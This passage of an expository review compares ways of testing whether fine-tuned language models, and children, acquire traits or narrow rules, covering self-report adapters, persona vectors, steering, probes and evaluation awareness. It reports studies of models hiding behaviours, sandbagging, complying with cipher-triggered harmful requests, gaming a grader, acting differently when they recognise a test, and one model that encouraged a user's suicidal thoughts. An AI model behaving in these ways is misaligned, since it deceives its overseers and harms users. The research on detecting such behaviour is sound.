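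The self-ratings were less reliable after the corrective training. In the trivia models, self-rated harm fell by 77% but measured harm fell by only 39%, so the self-ratings overstated how well the training had worked. The gap was mostly in the two smaller model sizes.

The rise also has a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly should also give the wrong answer to "are you good or evil?" Researchers could check this by asking it neutral questions about itself, such as whether it is a language model or a person. Only a general rule of answering wrongly should make it get these wrong.

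Models seldom describe what they have learned without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models of three sizes did so less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. They therefore trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of models with known behaviours so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models outside its training set. Of 56 that had been trained to hide concerning behaviours, 50 gave at least some correct descriptions of their behaviour.

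The adapter also produced many false reports. It tends to make models report behaviours from its own training, even when they don't have them. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the answers mentioned behaviour of this kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that don't underperform. Such an answer is about twice as likely from a model that underperforms, so it should raise someone's confidence that a model does so from 50% to only about 68%. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, roughly halved the rate of false reports with an adapter that also uses the model's training data. Their adapter detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, including broad misalignment that the data alone did not predict.

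### When a self-report tells a tester something

The same kind of ratio shows why an unprompted confession is worth more than a high score for honesty. The percentages here are invented.

| What the model says | If it has the disposition | If it does not | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that it is honest | 98% | 95% | 51% |
| Names an unflattering disposition that nobody mentioned | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |
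| Does not name that disposition | 90% | 99.5% | 47% |

A model's agreement that it has the disposition is almost no evidence that it does, because almost every model agrees. Silence is almost no evidence against the disposition, since most models that have it would also say nothing. The unprompted report is strong evidence, but 50% is a high starting probability for any one of the many things a model might have learned. Starting from 1%, the same report would raise the probability to only 17%, which is enough to justify a behavioural test but not to replace one.

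Even a correct report may not show whether the model learned a trait or a set of narrow rules. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a model trained to exploit the biases of the program that graded its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 known habits, including one that nobody had trained directly. Without it, the model reported two. But none of the reports mentioned the aim behind the habits, which was to get a higher grade. Someone who had only these reports might have concluded that the model had learned 16 separate rules.

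With children, it can help to follow up by asking "why?" If a girl says she likes to be kind "because the teacher gets cross", a tester can check what she does when the teacher is away. A model's answers may leave out the condition that matters most. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. For seven of them, the adapter's answers revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests but did not mention the cipher, so a tester who followed up in plain English would have seen only normal behavior.

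## What do persona vectors add to behavioural tests?

A model's self-report may omit the cue that triggers a behaviour, but its activations provide evidence that does not depend on self-report. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that researchers find by contrasting responses that express a trait with responses that suppress it. A tester can measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along that direction, both on the trained subject and on others.

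### Extracting the vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* introduced the method in 2025, using two small open models and traits such as "evil". Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, followed the same steps for ten traits, including outgoing, careless and self-interested. For each trait, a language model used a description to write five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it. It also wrote 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. The researchers used half of the questions to extract the vector and the other half to test it.

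The model under study then answered the same questions under both kinds of instruction while the researchers recorded its activations. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, they average the activations over all the words of a response, which leaves one list of numbers per response at each layer. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

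*v* = mean(trait) − mean(no trait)

Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of the questions' effect on the activations. Researchers usually compute a vector for every layer and keep the one that changes behaviour most.

To see how strongly a new activation *h* reflects the trait, they project it onto *v*:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. A higher projection means the activation lies further in the trait's direction.

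Projecting a model's activations onto a persona vector may add little to a behavioural test once the model has begun a harmful answer, because the activations then reflect the harmful words already written. Lambert describes a reading taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, that predicts how strongly the response will express the trait.

### An example with two numbers

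Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for responses that express malice and (0, 1) for responses that do not. Then *v* = (2, 0), and the projection of any activation is its first number. The second number is the same in both averages, so it has no effect on the projection.

Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, and its average activation on medical questions moves from (0.2, 1) to (1.7, 1.4). The projection has risen by 1.5, three-quarters of the distance between the two original averages. The table compares this model with a second one trained differently.

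| | Rise on medical questions | Rise on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The two models look identical on medical questions. Model A has moved towards malice on every subject, as expected if it had learned a general disposition. Model B has moved only where the training cue is present, which suggests a narrow rule or a gated disposition. A tester could distinguish these two explanations by measuring the projection on questions like the earlier one about running a hospital. A rule about treatments should leave the projection almost unchanged, while a malicious persona that appears in medical conversations should raise it by about 1.5.

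An average can also hide a gate. If the projection rose by 1.5 on one question in 15 and not at all on the others, the average rise would be 0.1, the same as Model B's. The tester should therefore look at each question separately and check what those with high readings have in common.

Model A's result doesn't prove that it learned a trait either, because fine-tuning may have changed its tone on every subject, and *v* may partly measure tone. A copy trained on good medical advice in the same format would show how much of the rise is unrelated to malice. If that copy's projection rose by 1.2 on all questions, the bad advice would account for only 0.3 of Model A's rise on medical questions and 0.2 on others. The deliberately narrow medical model provides another check, because its projections should resemble Model B's if the vector really measures breadth.

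Projections could be most useful where a behavioural score is zero, as it was for the models in which Soligo and colleagues found suppressed misalignment. A projection can take any value, so a small rise in the projection on general questions might have given an earlier warning of the misalignment.

### Steering as a causal check

A direction that merely accompanies a trait could still separate the two sets of responses. Researchers therefore use steering to see whether adding the vector makes the trait stronger:

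*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and a negative *α* pushes against the trait. Feng and colleagues had a language model score the responses to the held-out questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | No steering | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

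Steering easily made the model careless or nervous. It could not make the model noticeably more dependable, because its dependability score was already close to the maximum. The model also stayed fairly unselfish when steered toward self-interest, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its safety training. A poorly extracted vector could produce the same low scores, so the table alone does not confirm their explanation.

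The persona vectors for nervousness and carelessness point in somewhat similar directions, perhaps because anxious characters in stories also tend to be clumsy. If fine-tuning raised a model's projection onto the carelessness vector, a tester would need to check the nervousness vector too before deciding what the model had learned.

### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits came from four areas: the manner of clinicians, general personality, the qualities of elementary school teachers, and the conduct of agents. Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rate how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100, and sorted the traits into three groups:

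- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points from the strongest push.
- A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points.
- An intractable trait starts below 70 and gains less than that, or the researchers cannot extract a usable vector for it.

| Area | Qwen: natural | Qwen: steerable | Qwen: intractable | gpt-oss: natural | gpt-oss: steerable | gpt-oss: intractable |
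|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Teachers (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agents (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The natural traits were mostly those that developers want in an assistant. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the clinicians' traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. The traits that steering increased most were exaggerated or unwelcome ones, such as hyperbole and sycophancy.

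The groups show what a model does by default and what steering can make it do, but not whether it has a trait. A trait in the natural group could be a broad rule, such as always sounding patient. One in the steerable group could be a disposition that appears only with a cue the questions lacked, or something the model knows how to imitate.

Activations also contribute little to the sorting. Zeng and colleagues could reproduce 92.5% of the labels for Qwen and 88.5% of those for gpt-oss from the unsteered scores and whether the model refused to act out the trait. This high agreement is expected because the definitions use the same cut-off of 70, but it means that an ordinary behavioural test supplies most of the information in these labels. Persona vectors would add more if researchers compared projections across topics before and after fine-tuning.

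One finding did depend on steering. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once to Qwen, testing all 171 pairs of general traits. Both traits weakened substantially in 40 pairs, all of which combined two steerable traits. When a natural trait was paired with a steerable one, at least one of the two did not weaken substantially. This could mean that default dispositions are harder to disrupt, which is one thing people expect of a trait. But only three of the general traits were natural in Qwen, so the result rests on very few cases.

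The "evil" trait in gpt-oss shows why a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model lacks a disposition. The model refused to write evil examples, which left nothing to average into a vector. Zeng and colleagues took a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less restrained, and added it to the original. The average score for evil reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. On a scale from 0 to 100, a spread that large means that most responses were either very evil or showed almost none of the trait. Some of the remaining refusals began partway through the model's written reasoning, after it wrote that it was heading towards harmful content.

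Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so they cannot rule out that adding any vector that long would have had some of these effects. gpt-oss also graded its own responses. On three traits, its ratings of a third model's answers followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, but that does not test whether it grades its own responses more leniently.

### Scoring personality from activations

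*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes measuring personality from a model's activations, because questionnaires give unreliable scores for models. The method extracts a persona vector with contrasting prompts, then estimates where the model's activation for a neutral prompt falls along it. In the two-number example, responses without the trait are at 0 along the vector and responses with it are at 2. If a neutral prompt gives an activation of (0.5, 1), the simplest such score would be 25%, because 0.5 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 2.

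Ma and colleagues report that their scores vary much less than those of existing methods when the questionnaire or the model's role changes. This matters because an unstable score cannot describe a lasting disposition. But a stable score may still measure the wrong thing, or stay the same whether or not the model has the trait.

The endpoints also depend on how the model acts when told to show the trait. Suppose a second model exaggerates the trait more, so its responses average 4 instead of 2. With the same neutral activation, it would score 12.5% instead of 25%. A comparison between models could therefore reflect how strongly they act out the trait on instruction more than their ordinary character. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning is safer if the researcher keeps the original endpoints.

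### Do the directions hold on new data?

A persona vector is useful for detecting a trait only if it works on material unlike the prompts it came from. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested this with deception and sycophancy in two small Llama models. The study used probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict, for example, whether a response is deceptive from a weighted sum of activations. A probe that works well on one dataset often fails on another because it has learned a quirk of the first, such as its format.

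Mahadik and Skapars had a model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which the characters differed most. The main direction separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the default assistant was close to the honest group. Without further training, this direction also partly separated deceptive responses from honest ones on unseen datasets. They repeated the procedure for sycophancy, using ten datasets in all.

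They then trained new probes on only three numbers, each response's positions along the three main directions. Most of these probes transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. A probe with only three inputs can fit fewer quirks of its training dataset. The results are uncertain because some test sets had as few as 22 examples.

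The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Sycophancy may therefore be two separate dispositions in these models, much as Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait in children. But three of the five datasets came from the same benchmark, so the clusters could also reflect the design of the tests. Mahadik and Skapars raise a similar doubt about their own method, since the choice of characters may have created the clusters.

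#### When the persona changes

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction in a model's activations keeps its meaning when the model plays a different character. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do. They used these choices to calculate how much each model preferred each task, then trained a probe to predict those preferences from the model's activations. They call the probe's weights a preference vector.

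On new tasks, the probe's predictions of Gemma's preferences correlated with its actual preferences at 0.87. When the researchers trained the probe without a whole topic and then tested it on that topic, the correlation was still 0.83. A probe that had only learned that Gemma likes mathematics, for example, would have done much worse. The researchers also added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the vector's strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

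Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play an evil character. They took the probe's reading for responses that carried out harmful tasks and subtracted its reading for harmless versions of the same tasks. As a control, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers but does not make the choices.

| Harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Evil character |
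|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | 1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil instruction, Gemma's reading reversed and became higher for harmful tasks. The text encoder's reading moved in the same direction but did not reverse, shifting 2.2 points compared with Gemma's 5.7. The wording of the conversation may therefore explain part of the change, but probably not all of it. The vector seems to track what the current character prefers.

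Pushing along the preference vector made the evil character more evil but did not measurably make the default assistant more evil, which complicates using such vectors to detect a trait. If fine-tuning gives a model a new persona, a vector extracted beforehand may no longer represent the same thing. Researchers can check by extracting the vector again from the fine-tuned model and testing whether the old and new vectors point in similar directions and affect behaviour in similar ways.

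The preference vector partly transferred across characters. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that always predicted the assistant's preferences should have been wrong about the evil character's choices more often than right. Instead, the actual probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with those choices. This is evidence that the characters share some internal machinery, but the prediction is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation.

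### Does the vector measure the trait or the style?

Every response in the trait set came from a model that had been told to act in a certain way. An evil response may differ from an ordinary one in length and theatrical tone as well as malice, and all of these differences affect *v*. The vector could even reflect role-playing itself. Fine-tuning on melodramatic but harmless stories might then raise the projection onto "evil" without making the model more malicious.

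Researchers can reduce this risk by matching the two sets for length and tone, or by adding a control set of responses that are theatrical but kind. They can also test the vector on responses the model gave without being instructed to show the trait. The text encoder used by Gilg and colleagues is another good control, because a style that is visible in the text should affect the encoder too.

Successful steering does not remove the problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that many different vectors can have practically the same effect on a model's output. For small pushes, the change in the output is approximately *Jv*, where *J* is a table of how sensitive each possible next word is to each activation. If some other vector *v*₀ has no effect on the output, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

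*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

and adding *v*₀ to the steering vector changes nothing.

But it does change the projections. Suppose that in the two-number example only the first number affects the output, while the second records whether the user wrote in bullet points. Steering with (2, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (2, 2). If a change of format moves an activation by (0, 1.5), its projection onto (2, 0) stays the same, but its projection onto (2, 2) rises by (0 × 2 + 1.5 × 2)/√8, or about 1.06. A tester who had validated (2, 2) by steering would mistake the change of format for a large change in character.

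Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their argument on five traits in two small models. Adding random vectors at right angles to *v* changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. Two extraction methods gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions, nearly opposite in one case, yet the resulting scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

These experiments are less convincing than the algebra. The random additions all had a length of 1, so they would make little difference if *v* was much longer. If two opposed vectors have similar effects, perhaps neither has much effect. The experiments are informative only where steering with *v* clearly changes the trait compared with no steering.

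### Did training use this direction?

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that fine-tuning produced the behaviour through that direction. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model does not settle this even if the behaviour disappears, because subtraction could suppress the behaviour whatever its cause.

A better test is to intervene during training. Lambert describes adding the persona vector to the activations while the model learns, so that fitting the examples requires less change to the weights in that direction. The researchers then remove the vector. If the model still gives bad medical advice but the wider misalignment is gone, that misalignment probably depended on the vector's direction. If the model also failed to learn the bad medical advice, the test shows little, because the vector may have disrupted training.

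Persona vectors can also help predict how a dataset will change a model before the model is trained on it. Researchers compare the activations for each training response with those for the model's own response to the same question, and flag examples where the training response lies unusually far along the trait's direction. If this method correctly predicted which of several medical datasets would cause misalignment on other subjects, that would be stronger evidence than a measurement taken after training, because the researchers could not have adjusted their explanation to fit the result.

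Researchers can also look directly at what fine-tuning changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron, a single unit of the network, in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The paper uses this comparison to look for the neurons behind the trained behaviour in models with emergent misalignment and models with hidden triggers. It finds that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in the model's original training, which fits the idea that narrow training can strengthen a character the network already represents. Unlike a persona vector, this method doesn't require the researcher to name a trait first.

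### How reliable are these tools in practice?

Interest in reading activations has grown partly because models' answers and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Mahadik and Skapars, reviewing earlier research, note that probes for deception are not yet robust enough to work alone, so developers mostly use a probe that needs little compute to decide when to run a classifier that needs more.

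*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one network turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both networks for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

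Reading activations this way could fill a gap in behavioural tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has a gated disposition, and its test answers will not reveal that condition. If activations showed which test questions the model had recognised, researchers could compare its behaviour on the others. But the training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activation, whether or not they are true, so a description can score well and still mislead a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

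Measuring activations throughout a conversation can also reveal changes that develop gradually. Lambert describes the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default assistant from other characters it can play. In long conversations with a simulated user in distress, one model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant's end of the axis, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A test with one question per conversation would have missed this. When researchers stopped the activations from moving too far along the axis, harmful responses became much less common.

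### Is there anything comparable in children?

Psychologists have no persona vector for a child, so they cannot add a direction to her brain activity and see whether she becomes kinder. They can measure her heart rate or pupil size while she watches another child struggle, but these mainly show how physiologically aroused she is. She may be worried about the other child, afraid of getting into trouble or just excited. A persona vector that mixes malice with theatrical style has much the same problem.

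The comparison between Models A and B would still work with such a measure. Before a teacher begins praising a girl for lending pencils, an experimenter could record how much the girl's pupils dilate when the boy at her table has no pencil, and when a child she doesn't know has lost a mitten. The experimenter would repeat both scenes after two weeks of praise. Children who had received no praise would also see both scenes twice, because any scene becomes less interesting the second time. A stronger response to both scenes would suggest that the praise had a broad effect, and a stronger response to only the missing pencil would suggest a narrow one.

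A child's pupil response would be harder to interpret than a model's activations. Researchers can get a model to produce hundreds of examples with and without a trait, then use them to decide which activations to look for. A six-year-old told to act selfishly would be playing a game, so her pupils would probably respond to the game rather than to selfishness.

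## How can several imperfect tests be combined into one judgement?

A persona vector may pick up tone instead of the trait, a questionnaire may pick up flattery, and an agent may pass a behavioural test by following a rule that happens to give the right answer. Because the tests have different weaknesses, agreement between them can be better evidence than any single result. But agreement is evidence of a trait only if nothing else would produce it, so a tester has to consider other explanations first.

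### Broad rules and the wish to please

An agent that follows a broad rule, such as "give people whatever they ask for", should pass most transfer tests. The closest equivalent in children is a wish to please the experimenter. In *Happily Unhelpful*, parents named praise as the most likely motive for young children's helping, ahead of fun and caring for others. Parents can only guess at motives, but most also reported "unhelpful helping", which suggests that children often perform the act of helping without achieving its purpose.

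To exclude a rule, the tester needs a case in which the usual act serves no purpose. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* describes a test by Warneken in which an experimenter wanted a fallen can either picked up or left on the ground. A child with the rule "pick up what people drop" should pick it up in both cases. In *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, Paulus (2019) gave 101 children a choice between helping someone who needed help and someone who did not. Children aged three and a half preferred to help the person in need, but those aged one and a half did not. The younger children may have been following a rule about helping, or they may not have understood who needed it.

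A child who wants to please the experimenter would also leave the can on the ground if asked. To rule out this motive, the tester needs a person who doesn't notice the can fall and never learns who picked it up. For a model, the equivalent motive is getting a high score from the grader. A tester can distinguish this from concern for the user by asking questions where the two motives favor different answers, such as one where graders tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

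### Recognising the test

Models can usually tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89%. Within each company's models, the newest did best. These results measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on it.

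The evidence that models act on a suspicion of being tested is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. When one model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, it behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes, compared with 39% otherwise. But suspicion wasn't randomly assigned, so the scenes that looked staged may also have had more obvious hazards. In another episode, a model recognized the simulation in its reasoning, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with a hazardous pour. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either better or worse.

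In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. AI judges rated how much each test question looked like a test, and across 30 questions the ratings were unrelated to how much the answers had changed. But the judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7, so there were few natural-looking ones to compare.

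A better control uses questions that real people asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. But ordinary conversations seldom contain the temptations a tester wants to study, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

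The same problem arises with children, who may behave well only to protect their reputation. In *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions*, Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues (2012) let five-year-olds give another child either one sticker or four, without giving up any of their own. The five-year-olds were consistently generous only when the recipient knew what the options were. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, five-year-olds stole less when an unfamiliar child was watching, so fear of an adult's authority cannot explain the effect. Researchers can control for reputation by hiding the choice, for example by putting the stickers in opaque containers that only the giver can see into.

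### A disposition that was already there

Training may also activate a disposition that already existed. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for one in an open model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions, and the directions from four unrelated topics overlapped far more than random ones would.

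Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the reverse experiment is more informative. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, so the capacity for broad misalignment was already present. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models, where harmful fine-tuning strengthened existing features related to deception and manipulation.

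A model still behaves broadly if training only activated a disposition it already had, so this explanation mainly changes what one can say about the training. The theory that fine-tuning selects a persona from those learned earlier also does not predict how coherent that persona will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out. One can check whether training activated an existing disposition by running every test on the original model too, both normally and with an instruction to show the trait. If the instruction alone produces nearly the same pattern of answers, training probably strengthened something the model could already do.

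With children, the rival explanation is prior temperament. Praise may have encouraged children who were already kind but shy to act, rather than making them kind. Random assignment controls for differences between groups, but it doesn't rule this out. If this explanation is right, praise should have the most effect on children whose parents described them as kind but shy before the experiment.

### Errors by the judge

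An AI judge may score answers wrongly, and a person who codes videos of children may see more kindness in those who heard praise. To check the judge, Kaplan compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should differ only by chance. On questions about self-interest, the samples differed significantly for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. Two reviewers, one of them an AI, also labelled up to 60 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and they agreed with the judge 96% of the time when the answer took a clear position.

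Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it scores a model before and after training, but this is true only if the biases affect both scores equally. If training makes answers longer and the judge favours long answers, the bias will affect the second score more. AI judges can depend heavily on length. In the study by Contreras, their ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Comparing two samples from an unchanged model cannot reveal this problem, because both have the same style. A better check is to compare the trained model with a copy trained on harmless answers of the same length and format.

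In studies of children, the standard control is to use coders who don't know which group a child was in. This doesn't remove the halo effect, in which a coder who likes a child rates everything about her highly, but using a different coder for each trait would.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. To separate the two, they propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating all the scores.

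Suppose a researcher measures honesty and kindness in a large group of children through tasks, teachers' ratings and self-report. These invented correlations support the view that honesty and kindness are two separate traits. Correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait are in bold.

| | Honesty: tasks | Kindness: tasks | Honesty: teacher | Kindness: teacher | Honesty: self |
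|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness: tasks | 0.20 | | | | |
| Honesty: teacher | **0.50** | 0.10 | | | |
| Kindness: teacher | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.25 | | |
| Honesty: self | **0.40** | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.10 | |
| Kindness: self | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.30 |

The bold values meet three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They are well above zero, higher than the 0.10 correlation between different traits measured by different methods, and higher than the 0.20 to 0.30 correlations between different traits measured by the same method. A fourth criterion, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, can be tested only with at least three traits.

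In the next matrix, the scores share only a method:

| | Honesty: tasks | Kindness: tasks | Honesty: teacher | Kindness: teacher | Honesty: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness: tasks | 0.55 | | | | |
| Honesty: teacher | **0.10** | 0.10 | | | |
| Kindness: teacher | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.70 | | |
| Honesty: self | **0.10** | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.10 | |
| Kindness: self | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.60 |

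A teacher who thinks a child is honest also thinks the child is kind, but the teacher's honesty rating predicts the child's honesty on tasks no better than it predicts the child's kindness. Someone who saw only the 0.70 correlation between the honesty and kindness ratings might have taken it as evidence of a general good character.

Real data can resemble the second matrix. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Rated honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on a word-association test, and at 0.14 with courtesy on that test. The association test was unreliable, but correcting for noise raises these figures only to about 0.22 and 0.30, so rated honesty still correlates less with tested honesty than with tested courtesy.

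The methods must also differ enough from each other. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the matrix to models by comparing two personality questionnaires, which is close to using one method twice. But even small changes of method can matter. Contreras asked models about the same habits through direct statements and short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation of −0.07).

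*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports a more successful matrix for models that play assigned characters. Measurements of the same trait by different methods had an average correlation of 0.73, and 68% of 360 comparisons met all three criteria. This shows that the models portrayed their characters fairly consistently, but not that training gave them a trait, since they were following a description.

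The matrix describes differences between individuals, as the correlations in the Character Education Inquiry did. To study training, a researcher could fine-tune many copies of a model on different data and correlate the changes in their scores.

Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for why two methods of measuring a trait disagree: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing and each response is specific to its own test. A learner with a collection of narrow rules would fit the third explanation.

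### Turning results into odds

A matrix needs many learners, but for a single model or child, a tester can combine results by multiplying likelihood ratios, as with the individual tests earlier. Suppose the tester begins with even odds between a trait and a narrow rule and gets three positive results. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Result | If it learned a trait | If it learned a narrow rule | Ratio |
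|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour transfers to a new subject | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 |
| Self-report matches the trait | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Projection rises outside the trained subject | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.00 |

The odds in favour of a trait become

1 × 2.67 × 1.17 × 4.00 ≈ 12.4

or about 12 to 1, which is 93% confidence.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tests are independent within each hypothesis. For example, among models that learned a narrow rule, those that pass the transfer test must be no more likely than the rest to show a raised projection. That could easily be false if fine-tuning made a model's tone more dramatic everywhere, because the tone might both mislead the judge of the transfer test and raise the projection. Suppose that 60% of the rule-learners that pass the transfer test also show a raised projection, compared with 20% of all rule-learners. The projection's ratio then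 falls from 4 (0.8/0.2) to 1.33 (0.8/0.6), and the final odds fall to about 4 to 1. If the self-report and projection add nothing once the transfer result is known, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, or 73% confidence.

The 0.2 for the projection also depends on comparing the model with a copy trained on harmless data. Kaplan found that fine-tuning one model on correct medical advice did not make its behaviour worse, but moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as then adding harmful content did. If the projection rises after nearly any fine-tuning, its ratio without that comparison is close to 1, and the odds in the example are about 3 to 1.

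Rewording a question adds less evidence than it seems to. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question about self-interest, and because the paraphrases got similar answers, the variance of some comparisons was up to three times as large. Where it tripled, 180 answers provided about as much evidence as 60 independent ones.

Results can also conflict. If the transfer test fails while the other two results stay positive, its ratio becomes 0.2/0.7, and the odds are only 1.3 to 1. Before accepting those odds, a tester should look for a reason for the conflict. Kaplan trained one model on data that was three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its answers about self-interest were only 1.2 percentage points less aligned than those of a copy trained on correct advice. But its internal reading had moved 71% as far as that of a copy trained only on harmful advice. The behavioural test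 had missed the change because reasoning was switched on. With reasoning switched off, the model's answers were 30.4 points less aligned.

#### Adding the broad rule

The odds of 12 to 1 compare a trait only with a narrow rule. A broad rule could produce the same three results, so the next table includes it and starts with equal confidence in all three explanations. The table again assumes that the tests are independent, and the last test is a case where the usual act would do harm.

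| | Trait | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour transfers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Self-report matches | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Projection rises elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Confidence after three results** | **62%** | **5%** | **33%** |
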